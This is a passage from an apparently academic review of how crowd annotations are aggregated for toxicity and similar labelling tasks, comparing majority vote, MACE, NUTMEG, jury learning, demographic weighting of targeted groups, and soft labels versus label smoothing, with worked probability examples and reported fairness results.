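MACE, Hovy and colleagues' model, is simpler. For each item, annotator $j$ gives the true label with probability $\theta_j$, the annotator's competence. Otherwise the annotator "spams", drawing a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item. A spamming annotator might always click the first option, for example. Under this model, anyone who tries gets the right answer. On the three tasks with expert labels, estimated competence correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each annotator got right. For Cohen's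 kappa, a common measure of agreement between annotators, the correlation with that share ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

Both models allow only one true label per item, so they treat consistent disagreement as inaccuracy. Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a group, M, whose honest answers differ from everyone else's on a fifth of items. I will call these items divisive.

Each item has two possible labels, and every annotator picks the wrong one by their own group's standard 10% of the time. An annotator outside M therefore matches the larger group's answers 90% of the time. An equally careful member of M matches them on 90% of the shared items but only 10% of the divisive ones, or 74% overall.

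If the estimated truth follows the larger group, Dawid and Skene's method will give a vote from M about half the weight of a vote from anyone else, measured in log-odds. If spammers pick between the two labels at random, MACE will estimate competence at about 0.48 for members of M and 0.80 for everyone else. Both methods also discount M's votes on the four fifths of items where M agrees with everyone else.

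Something similar happens with real annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and two other scoring methods on two datasets whose spammers earlier researchers had identified. Spammers made up 15% of the annotators who rated the safety of AI conversations and 19% of the crowd-workers who answered an opinion survey. Removing the lowest-scoring annotators worked best when fewer than 5% of all annotators were removed. Beyond that, the average label drifted away from the honest annotators' average, and the methods often removed people who merely disagreed.

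Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, and a spammer who always picks the most popular answer often agrees with the majority. This weakens the case for treating dissent as error, because some of the worst annotators rarely dissent. A lone dissenting label may still be a mistake, though, because honest annotators make mistakes too.

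### What voting does to the gap between groups

The convergence argument also applies to fairness. Singer and colleagues, in their paper on fair aggregation, measure fairness by demographic parity, which compares how often items in two groups receive the positive label:

$$\Delta=\left|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)\right|.$$

Here $A$ is a property of the item, such as whether a comment mentions a particular group, not of the annotators. If 30% of comments that mention Muslims and 20% of other comments get the label "toxic", the gap is 0.10.

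They prove that the gap in the majority votes converges to the gap in the true labels if annotators err independently and enough of them are competent on both groups' items. Let $g$ be the share of annotators who are right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and $b$ the share who are worse than chance but right with probability at least $C$. The condition is that, as the crowd grows,

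$$g(1+2\varepsilon)+2Cb>1.$$

In the worst case the bad annotators are always wrong, so $C=0$ and $g$ must exceed $1/(1+2\varepsilon)$. The competent annotators then have to make up 56% of the crowd if they are right at least 90% of the time, and 83% if they are right only 60% of the time.

The upper bound on the difference between the two gaps shrinks exponentially with the number of annotators. When every annotator is right 90% of the time, each extra one multiplies the bound by 0.6. With five annotators the bound is still 0.16, which is larger than many gaps a developer would care about.

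In a simulation with mostly competent annotators, majority vote widened the gap when fewer than 15 people labelled each item. Suppose, for example, that annotators independently flag 60% of ambiguous posts about one group and 50% of ambiguous posts about another. A majority vote of five annotators will flag 68% and 50%, which widens the gap from 10 to 18 percentage points. Posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus had three annotators each, so the theorem offers little reassurance about datasets like that one.

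Convergence does not necessarily remove the gap. If comments mentioning Muslims really are toxic more often, perhaps because Muslims receive more abuse, a large and competent crowd's labels will reflect that difference. Whether this is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Perfect labels would satisfy equal opportunity, because every toxic comment in both groups would be labeled toxic, but they would violate demographic parity.

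For developers who want parity anyway, Singer and colleagues propose an algorithm called FairCrowd, which raises the estimated probability required for a positive label in one group and lowers it in the other. If the groups are the same size, the thresholds might be 0.6 and 0.4. In their tests, this usually reduced agreement with the true labels, though only barely for majority votes on whether defendants would reoffend.

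Keeping the minority labels would be a poor substitute for such a correction. If annotators make random errors 10% of the time in both directions, averaging their individual labels reduces a true gap of 0.10 to 0.08. The labels look more equal because random errors shrink every difference, including those a moderator needs to know about.

Majority vote can also miss items in rare classes, even when each item has one true label. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the crowd has to be competent on each class separately, which is harder to guarantee for rare classes. Across 16 two-class datasets, majority vote found 73% of the items in the rarer class, and Dawid and Skene's method found 81%. The paper's model, which estimates each annotator's skill and each item's difficulty separately for each class, found 86%.

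These gains can come with worse overall performance. On one set of Amazon reviews, the new model raised recall for the rarer class from 83% to 94%, but the F1 score averaged over both classes fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Still, the result shows how the lawyer who alone ticks elder law could be right without having a different perspective, since some annotators are better at spotting rare things.

### What a lone dissent reveals

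How much should one dissenting vote change a developer's mind? In the group M example, a fifth of annotators belong to M, a fifth of items are divisive and the error rate is 10%. Suppose five randomly chosen annotators label an item, and four give the larger group's answer while one gives the other label.

If the item isn't divisive, one of the five must have slipped while four did not. The probability is

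$$5\times0.1\times0.9^4=0.328.$$

If the item is divisive, a random annotator gives M's answer either by belonging to M and answering correctly or by being outside M and slipping. That has probability $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$, so the probability of exactly one such vote is

$$5\times0.26\times0.74^4=0.390.$$

The two probabilities are close, so the split is weak evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the item is divisive is

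$$\frac{0.2\times0.390}{0.2\times0.390+0.8\times0.328}=0.23.$$

One dissent on a panel of five raises the probability that the item is divisive only from 20% to 23%. (The figure would be 24% if it included the rare panels in which four people give the answer that the larger group rejects.) Any one annotator is 2.6 times as likely to dissent on a divisive item as on other items, but the other four are less than half as likely to agree with each other, so the two effects nearly cancel.

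Even on a divisive item, the lone dissenter may be someone outside M who made a mistake. When those mistakes are counted, only about 16% of lone dissents in this example express M's real answer, and the rest are mistakes. A model trained on all the lone dissents would learn mostly noise from them.

Now suppose the developer knows that the dissenter is the panel's only member of M. The other four votes are equally likely whether or not the item is divisive, so they cancel out. What remains is a 90% chance of this vote if the item is divisive and a 10% chance if it isn't:

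$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}=0.69.$$

The same vote now raises the chance from 20% to 69%. The table repeats both calculations for other error rates.

| Error rate | Item is divisive, dissenter unknown | Item is divisive, dissenter is the only member of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |

When annotators are very careful, a single dissenting label is evidence that the item is divisive, even if we don't know who gave it. But if annotators make errors 20% of the time, a single dissent makes the item slightly less likely to be divisive than it was before anyone labeled it, because divisive items tend to split annotators more evenly.

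The number of matching dissents matters too. At the 10% error rate, two anonymous dissents among five labels, or three among ten, would put the chance at about half. One among ten would lower it to about 10%. So extra labels help mainly by showing whether a dissent recurs.

### Separating a group's answers from its errors

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that uses this kind of information about annotators. The model still allows for annotator errors but does not assume that everyone shares one true answer.

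NUTMEG extends MACE by giving each item $i$ a separate true label $T_{ik}$ for each group $k$. Annotator $j$ gives their own group's true label with probability $\theta_j$, their competence, and otherwise draws a label from a personal distribution $\xi_j$ that doesn't depend on the item. The fitting procedure searches for the group labels and competences that best explain all the votes. A different true label for M is a good explanation when members of M dissent on the same items, but low competence is a better one when their dissent is scattered across items.

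When nobody from a group has labelled an item, NUTMEG can fill in the group's answer from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers. This is a rough guess, and the researchers didn't use it when they trained language models on the results.

The first test of NUTMEG used simulated data, where everyone's true opinion was known. It had 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a larger and a smaller group, and 500 items with two possible labels and five votes each. The share of divisive items ranged from 0 to 100%, and the average spamming rate ranged from 0 to 25%. A spammer picked one of the two labels at random, so a 10% spamming rate means that about 5% of labels were wrong.

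Majority vote, MACE, Dawid and Skene's method and two related models all recovered the larger group's answers well, but did worse on the smaller group's as divisive items became more common. NUTMEG recovered both, without losing accuracy on the larger group. Its competence estimates correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. MACE's had reached a correlation of about 0.90 on tasks with expert answers, so they were much less trustworthy when groups really differed.

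However, when groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, and more spam made this worse. A developer who used it on a task with few real group differences could mistake noise for a group's opinion and preserve it.

The researchers then fixed the spamming rate at 10% and the share of divisive items at 20%, and varied the size of the smaller group and the number of votes per item. The table shows how accurately NUTMEG recovered the smaller group's answers.

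| Labels per item | Group is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of annotators, but 15 labels weren't enough to reach that accuracy for a group that made up 10%. This is because small groups are often absent from the panel. If a group makes up 10% of annotators, about 59% of randomly chosen panels of five will include none of its members.

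The groups agree on 80% of the items, so a developer who used the overall majority vote as the smaller group's answer would be right about 80% of the time. NUTMEG did worse than that for a 10% group with three, five or seven labels per item, and for a 20% group with three. When data are this scarce, the majority's answer is a better guide to what the smaller group thinks than an estimate based on the group's own few votes. This is probably the best argument for majority vote on small panels, and it holds even for someone who cares only about the smaller group.

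### Does removing errors help a trained model?

To test whether cleaner labels produce better models, Ivey and colleagues used a public dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings. They divided the annotators by age, gender, race or education, ran NUTMEG on each division, and trained a small language model with a separate output head for each group. They compared it with models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels, and on every annotator's raw labels with one head per annotator. They measured how closely the predictions matched each group's distribution of labels in votes from annotators left out of training.

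On politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave significantly better predictions than all three alternatives for every demographic division except race. Even majority vote often did better than the raw labels, as one would expect if minority labels were errors.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing noise. The model trained on raw labels had to learn a separate head for each annotator from relatively few examples, and the researchers didn't test soft labels, which avoid that problem. In Kurniawan and colleagues' comparison on six datasets, soft labels usually beat majority vote. The majority-vote and MACE models also made one prediction for all groups, while the NUTMEG model made one for each group. Some of NUTMEG's advantage may therefore come from having a separate head for each group. Training the same heads on a plain majority vote within each group would show how much.

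The methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness. The researchers concluded that there was no systematic variation by group for NUTMEG to find. In many of the examples they read, the label depended on sarcasm or on whether the annotator minded swearing in a friendly compliment, and neither had much to do with the groups they had used. This counts against the claim that minority labels carry the views of social groups, which people make most often about tasks like offensiveness. It doesn't show that the dissenting votes were errors, though, because someone who dislikes swearing has a real preference, whatever their age or race.

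The case for discarding minority labels is therefore strongest when annotators often make mistakes, the group of concern is small and each item has few anonymous votes. With three votes per post and an error rate of 10%, most lone dissents will be mistakes unless real disagreement is very common. The case is much weaker with careful annotators, ten or more votes per item, or a group that makes up a third of the pool. A developer can choose the number of votes and recruit more people from a small group, but has to measure the error rate, for example by asking annotators to label some items twice or by auditing a sample of dissenting labels. Knowing who dissented can matter as much as any of these factors, as the jump from 23% to 69% shows. Some models use that information both to clean the labels and to make predictions.

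## The case for weighting dissent by who the annotator is

When only one annotator objects to a tweet about a mosque, the objection may be a mistake, or it may come from the only Muslim on the panel. Some researchers therefore think that developers deciding which minority labels to keep should give more weight to how the dissenters relate to the text than to how many dissenters there are.

### Why targeted groups might judge better

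The argument is mostly about toxicity, and it has three premises:

1. Members of the group that a text targets are better placed than other people to judge whether it is harmful, because they know the harm better or because they suffer it.
2. They make up a small share of most annotator pools.
3. They judge some of these texts differently from everyone else.

If all three are true, majority vote will tend to overrule these annotators on exactly the texts where their judgement should count most.

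Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for trusting targeted groups, their knowledge and the harm they suffer, but these call for different evidence. If the reason is knowledge, a well-informed outsider should count as much as a member. For example, they cite research in which specialists who knew a community's language made better-informed judgements of gang-related tweets than annotators without that background. They also cite a finding that annotators were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive when told that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. In that case, a line in the instructions supplied some of the missing knowledge. But if the reason is that the group suffers the harm, no instructions could give outsiders the same claim to decide.

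It is easy to check whether targeted groups are small in a given pool. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, counted who labelled what in Measuring Hate Speech, a public collection of social media posts:

| Group the posts target | Labels | Labels from members of that group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7,394 | 621 | 8% |
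| Black | 24,051 | 2,292 | 10% |
| Latinx | 8,956 | 700 | 8% |
| White | 10,328 | 7,825 | 76% |

At these rates, a random panel of three annotators for a post about Black people would include no Black annotator about 74% of the time and have a Black majority less than 3% of the time. For posts about White people, White annotators are usually already the majority.

It is less clear how often targeted groups disagree with everyone else. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) cites Larimore and colleagues (2021), who found that White and non-White annotators rated racist language significantly differently, and Sap and colleagues (2022), who found that conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000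 annotations for offensiveness, politeness and other tasks from 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. It concludes that annotators' backgrounds play a significant role in their judgements. But a developer may learn very little about any one vote from a statistically significant difference between groups.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to act on the argument. It used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, in which five people rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The model predicts how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment by combining representations of the comment, the individual annotator and the annotator's groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation.

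The user then chooses what kind of person should sit in each of the jury's seats, usually twelve. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and returns the median of those averages. The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment, so a user might reserve six of the twelve seats for women whenever a comment mentions #metoo.

The model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on aggregated ratings. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for a little under a third of the improvement. The rest came from learning individuals' habits.

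The standard classifier also predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. Its average error was 0.87 for White annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.60 and 0.65. This is good evidence that a model trained on pooled ratings to give each comment a single prediction can fit a minority group's judgements less well. But these averages cover comments on every subject, so they don't show whether the problem is worse for comments about Black people.

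Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries, and analysed the 16 usable juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original annotator pool would have supplied, and their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. Two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time on those comments, compared with 37% on the rest.

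Some of that 14% probably comes from changing the model rather than the jurors. A better comparison would be between the moderators' juries and juries with the same make-up as the original pool. The researchers also didn't measure whether the changed decisions treated groups more equally. They describe jury learning as a fair procedure but don't promise fair outcomes.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

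Jury learning requires the user to notice whom a comment targets and choose suitable jurors. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein automated both steps on the same dataset. One part of their system, based on the language model GPT-2, lists the groups a comment might harm. The other part, based on RoBERTa, predicts an annotator's rating from the comment, a short description of the annotator, such as a politically independent White woman aged 55 to 64, and her answers to a survey about online content. For each comment, the system predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to the listed groups.

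The table gives average errors in points on the rating scale, with a model that reads only the text as the baseline.

| What the model predicts | Text only | Text, demographics and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, all annotators | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Individual ratings, targeted group | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating, all annotators | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Average rating, targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 |

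The fall from 0.76 to 0.59 is the main result, because it concerns the judgement that should count most under this argument. But the text-only baseline predicted members of the targeted group almost exactly as well (0.89) as annotators in general (0.88). If majority-style training silenced targeted groups on these comments, the model's error for them should have been clearly higher. The gap between 0.49 and 0.76 for average ratings doesn't show such silencing, since a panel of five usually has only one or two members of the targeted group, and an average over so few people is harder to predict.

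One possible explanation is that the system often picked the wrong group. It named exactly the right groups in 58% of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, and at least one right group in 81%. Its targets also included teenagers and racists, and few people who argue for deferring to the targeted group mean those groups.

Adding annotators' survey answers to the text lowered the error on individual ratings to 0.79, the same as adding their demographics. A model given only the annotator's race, or only whether the annotator thought toxic posts were a problem, did no better than the text-only model, with errors of 0.88 and 0.87. But a model given both of these, plus the annotator's social media use, matched the one given every demographic trait.

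### Separate modules for annotators and targets

Neither system was tested for group fairness in the sense of equal recall. Gupta and colleagues tested for it in November 2026, using a model built around the relation between the annotator's group and the target's group.

The obvious design would give the model a separate output head for each pair of groups, such as Black annotators judging posts about Asian people. With four racial groups this means sixteen heads, several of which would have to learn from about 1% of the labels. Gupta and colleagues instead add a contribution from the annotator's group $a$ and one from the target group $t$ to the representation of the text:

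$$z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents the text, $e_a$ and $e_t$ are learned vectors for the two groups, and the matrices $W_a$ and $W_t$ convert them to the same size as $h(x)$. One head for the annotator's group and one for the target group then score the result, and the model adds the scores:

$$\ell = g_a(z) + g_t(z).$$

A Black annotator's label on a post about Asian people trains only the parts that all groups share, the module for Black annotators, and the module for Asian targets. With 20 annotator groups and 20 target groups, the model would need 40 modules, whereas a design with a separate head for each pair would need 400 heads. The model can still learn something specific to a pair, because the annotator group's head takes as input a $z$ that already includes the target's contribution.

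The trained model can predict how each annotator group would judge a post. To reach a single answer, the developer sets a weight $\pi(a,t)$ for each annotator group on posts about each target group, with the weights for a target adding up to 1. The model returns the label with the highest weighted probability:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y \sum_a \pi(a,t)\,P(y\mid x,a,t).$$

Suppose the model predicts a 0.7 probability that Black annotators would judge a post about Black people toxic, and a 0.4 probability for each of the Asian, Latinx and White groups. With equal weights the average is 0.475, so the post stays up. With all the weight on Black annotators it is 0.7, so the model flags the post. The developer can switch between these policies without retraining.

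In the experiments, the researchers gave all the weight to annotators from the targeted group. They compared their model with two others. One was a version of Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's approach, which adds a description of the annotator's group to the text. The other was the researchers' own older design, which has a head for each target group but ignores who the annotator is. They tested the new model with training data that kept every label and with data that combined the labels within each racial group into one. The table shows the results on Measuring Hate Speech when the model knows whom each post targets.

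| Model | Recall: Asian | Recall: Black | Recall: Latinx | Recall: White | Equal opportunity gap | F1 (average over groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, every label | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| New model, one label per racial group | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Annotator's group described in the text | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Separate head for each target group | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

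The gap narrowed because recall rose for every group, and most for the groups the other models served badly. Precision (the share of flagged posts that were really toxic) was also higher, so the new model didn't raise recall by flagging posts indiscriminately. Even the version with one label per racial group had an average precision of 0.73, against 0.66 and 0.59 for the two older designs.

The experiment leaves out two comparisons needed to support weighting dissent by who the annotator is. No model was trained on ordinary majority votes, so the results can't show that keeping minority labels made anything fairer. Every result also gives full weight to the targeted group, so the experiment can't show how much the weighting contributed. The new model might beat the older ones by a similar margin with equal weights because its design is better.

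The comparison between the two kinds of training data is the closest thing to a test of minority labels. Combining the labels within each racial group discards dissent inside the group, while keeping every label preserves it. Keeping every label raised F1 slightly but left the equal opportunity gap, the measure of fairness here, at 0.17. The gap stayed the same because recall changed only for posts about White people, which had neither the highest nor the lowest recall.

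The results for small groups are also fragile. Only 621 labels came from Asian annotators judging posts about Asian people, and the test set contained a fifth of the posts, so the recall of 0.53 is based on roughly 125 labels at most. Recall counts only the toxic ones, so if half were toxic, classifying three of them differently would change recall by about five percentage points.

Outside an experiment, a moderation system has to infer whom a post targets. When the researchers replaced the known targets with a detector's output, the new model's gap rose to 0.20, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 for the other two models. The new model still had the highest recall on posts about Asian, Black and Latinx people, but on posts about White people it tied with the design that ignores the annotator. The detector assigned 11% of the labels on posts about Black people, and 16% of those on posts about Asian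 people, to the "White" category, an error that gives White annotators the decision under own-group weighting.

### Does knowing the group tell you the judgement?

The most serious objection is that demographics are a poor predictor of how a person will label a text. Inferring an individual's judgement from a group average is an ecological fallacy. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues added layers to a toxicity model for groups of annotators who shared a trait, such as an age band. According to Zhang and Çöltekin, the model did no better than one without these layers or one that assigned annotators to groups at random.

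Some newer work seems to point the other way. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built DiADEM, a model that learns how much importance to give each demographic trait when predicting annotators' labels. Race and age were the most important traits on two datasets, one about political offence and the other, DICES, about the safety of conversations with AI systems. On DICES, DiADEM tracked disagreement between annotators with a correlation of 0.75.

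But even the most useful of several traits can be of little use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured the share of variation between people labelling the same item that each trait explains. No single trait explained more than 1.7% on DICES, 2.6% on POPQUORN or 6.2% on D3CODE, a third dataset. Two annotators from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups, when overall agreement was 63–71%. These findings are compatible with DiADEM's correlation, because a model can predict that a conversation will divide people without predicting who will be on which side.

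Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the most careful test of the objection in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and conversational safety. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more, and demographics added nothing once the model had the ID.

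Demographics made almost no difference when the model was tested on annotators it had never seen. The researchers suspected that the model had been using unusual combinations of traits to recognise individuals. For example, if only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree, those traits identify her. They found that the earlier gains came mainly from annotators with unique combinations of traits, with little improvement for those with common ones.

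This casts doubt on the results of Fleisig, Abebe and Klein. They tested their model on new comments but not on new annotators, and fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person. The model may therefore have partly learned the habits of individuals. However, adding annotator ID numbers made its predictions worse, which is evidence against that explanation unless the model was bad at using numbers, as the researchers suspect. Gupta and colleagues' model is less prone to this problem because it is given only which of four racial groups an annotator belongs to.

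### Replies to the objection

Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 experiment failed because single traits are too crude. They used the same toxicity data but gave the model several traits at once and trained it to place annotators closer together when they agree. The model predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 0.645, against 0.543 for a per-annotator model and 0.486 for a model trained on majority votes. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues (2025) also found that combining traits improved predictions on four tasks.

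However, richer combinations of traits also make individual annotators easier to identify. Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, so the same people appear in training and testing. In their second dataset, on hate speech, at most one of the 2,263 annotators in the test set was missing from the training set. Their main comparison also lacks a text-only model trained on individual labels, which would show how much of the gain comes from the traits and how much from using individual labels instead of a majority vote.

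A more convincing reply is that annotator demographics help under certain conditions. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset in 1,400 random ways, always testing on new comments and new annotators. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random hateful example above a random non-hateful one. Demographics helped most when annotators mostly agreed on the training data but often disagreed on the test data. In one favourable case, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%, while randomly shuffled demographics lowered it slightly, so the gain depended on giving the model each annotator's actual traits. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, also report that their demographic model does especially well on datasets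 with high disagreement.

These gains are small. In Cai and Zafarani's main comparison on Measuring Hate Speech, adding demographics never raised a trained model's AUC by more than 0.6 points. They conclude that a model should use demographics selectively. The model they built predicts from the text alone, then uses the annotator's traits to adjust that prediction, mainly when it is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues reply instead that individual labels are the wrong test, because a small difference between groups barely affects predictions of one person's label but matters a lot for predictions of a group's average. Suppose members of a group have a 50% chance of calling a certain post offensive, and other people have a 40% chance. If a developer uses 40% to predict one member's label, the expected squared error is 0.26. Using the correct 50% lowers it only to 0.25, because one person's answer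 is mostly unpredictable. For the average of 25 members, the same correction halves the error, from 0.02 to 0.01.

Their results fit this account. For trained models, adding demographics slightly worsened predictions of individual labels but reduced the squared error for group averages by about 9%, and for the average of all annotators by 21% to 38%. Some of this improvement may come simply from making the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the post tends to predict the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so the average of its answers is likely to be close to 0 or 1. Anything that makes the answers vary could bring that average closer to a divided panel's. Shuffling the traits, as Cai and Zafarani did, would help to separate this effect from that of the demographic information itself.

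The reply matters because a moderation system that defers to Muslims on posts about Muslims has to estimate what Muslims tend to think of a post, but doesn't have to predict each person's vote. The reply is less useful to a developer who has only one dissenting label from one Muslim annotator. In the previous section's worked example, that label was strong evidence only because we assumed the group consistently disagreed with everyone else on a fifth of the items. In real data, the differences may be much weaker.

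The effects of annotator identity may also be stronger on texts about the annotator's own group. The figures from Wang and colleagues cover all the items in each dataset, many of which have nothing to do with that group. Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem to be strongest when the content matches the annotator's identity, as with LGBTQ annotators and homophobic posts. A direct test would repeat the measurements only on posts about a group, comparing its members with everyone else and using annotators who were not in the model's training data.

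If demographics remain weak predictors even there, a developer could ask annotators about their attitudes instead, since the survey question about toxic posts was at least as informative as race. But weighting by attitude comes close to choosing the answer in advance. Giving more weight to people who think toxic posts are a problem will probably result in more posts being labelled toxic, whether or not those people know anything about the group concerned.

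### Privacy, exposure and the choice of group

To weight annotators by who they are, a developer has to collect and store personal information about them. Gordon and colleagues warn that traits such as sexual orientation are highly private, and that an attacker might recover them by linking the dataset to other records. This is a realistic worry because most profiles in Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's data are rare. The finding that a language model can recognise individuals by their demographics makes it worse, because the most identifiable annotators are often from the small groups the method is meant to include.

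Asking annotators for less personal information reduces the risk. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein needed only race and two survey questions, and Gupta and colleagues need only the annotator's racial group. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that where a government or a hostile majority persecutes a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves to an annotation company at all.

Recruiting targeted annotators also means asking people to read attacks on their own group. Black annotators gave 2,292 of the 24,051 labels on posts about Black people in Measuring Hate Speech. For them to give half, or about 12,000, a developer would need about five times as many Black annotators, or would have to show each one about five times as many of these posts. The three teams that built these systems reused labels that other researchers had collected, so none had to decide how much of this reading is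 reasonable to ask for, or what to pay for it.

Someone has to decide which group a text concerns and how much its members' views should count. This can be hard, because some posts accuse one group of hurting another, and both could claim to be the target. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could set the weights to favour a group that is already privileged, and they recommend publishing the weights. Majority vote also weights groups, according to how many of their members happen to be in the annotator pool, but developers seldom have to defend those weights.

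## The case that softer training targets explain the gain

A sceptic could argue that the gain doesn't depend on what the dissenting annotators said, let alone on their race or religion, which some developers use to weight annotators. Training on the majority vote teaches a model to be completely certain about every text. Any less certain target should make the model's predictions less extreme, and less extreme predictions might score more evenly across groups even if the minority labels contained no useful information.

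For example, suppose five annotators split three to two on every post about disabled people and agree on every other post. Half the posts in each group get a majority of "offensive" votes, so the share of "offensive" votes is 0.6 or 0.4 for posts about disabled people and 1 or 0 for the others. The table shows soft F1, the measure used in the legal study, for models that have learned their targets perfectly.

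| Training target | Posts about disabled people | Other posts | Fairness ratio | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (1 or 0) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 for the majority label on every post | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Soft labels (the real shares) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The method in the middle row reaches parity without using any dissenting votes. Making the model less confident on every post helps on contested posts and hurts on unanimous ones, so the two scores become equal. Real soft labels also reach parity, so a fairness ratio can't distinguish the two methods.

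This explanation only works if annotators disagree more about the worse-served group's texts. A researcher could check this on TAG, the collection of legal requests, by comparing how often the lawyers disagreed about requests from people inside and outside each group.

### Softening every target equally

The middle row is an example of label smoothing, a standard way to curb overconfidence that needs only one label per text. It takes a fixed amount of probability $\alpha$ from the majority label $y$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

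$$t_k=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With two classes and $\alpha=0.4$, this gives the majority label 0.8 and the other label 0.2.

Raising the temperature of soft labels also makes targets less extreme, but only where annotators disagreed. The next table compares the two methods when five people label a post as hateful, offensive or normal. Each cell gives the targets in that order.

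| Votes | Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.3$ | Soft labels | Soft labels at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 |

Label smoothing softens the targets for all three posts in the same way. Temperature leaves the unanimous post's target unchanged and assigns no probability to a class that nobody chose. So whenever the temperature test on the legal requests softened the targets, it also used the dissenting votes.

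Some evidence that softer targets can improve fairness without dissent comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) softened the teacher's probabilities with a temperature, using the same formula as for votes. On two image datasets and HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, students generally became fairer as the temperature rose, though not at extreme temperatures of 20 to 40. The fairness measures were demographic parity and equalized odds, which depend on the model's decisions, not its confidence.

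The soft targets did not directly include minority labels. But a teacher's probabilities vary by example and may indicate which posts are hard to classify. The experiment therefore shows that softer targets can improve fairness without minority labels, but not that they can do so without information about individual posts.

### What smoothing does not reproduce

The best comparison of real soft labels with label smoothing uses ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small language model on the majority labels, the full vote shares, and the majority labels with five amounts of smoothing.

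Kohli then tested whether the models were least certain about the items that divided people most. The test uses entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

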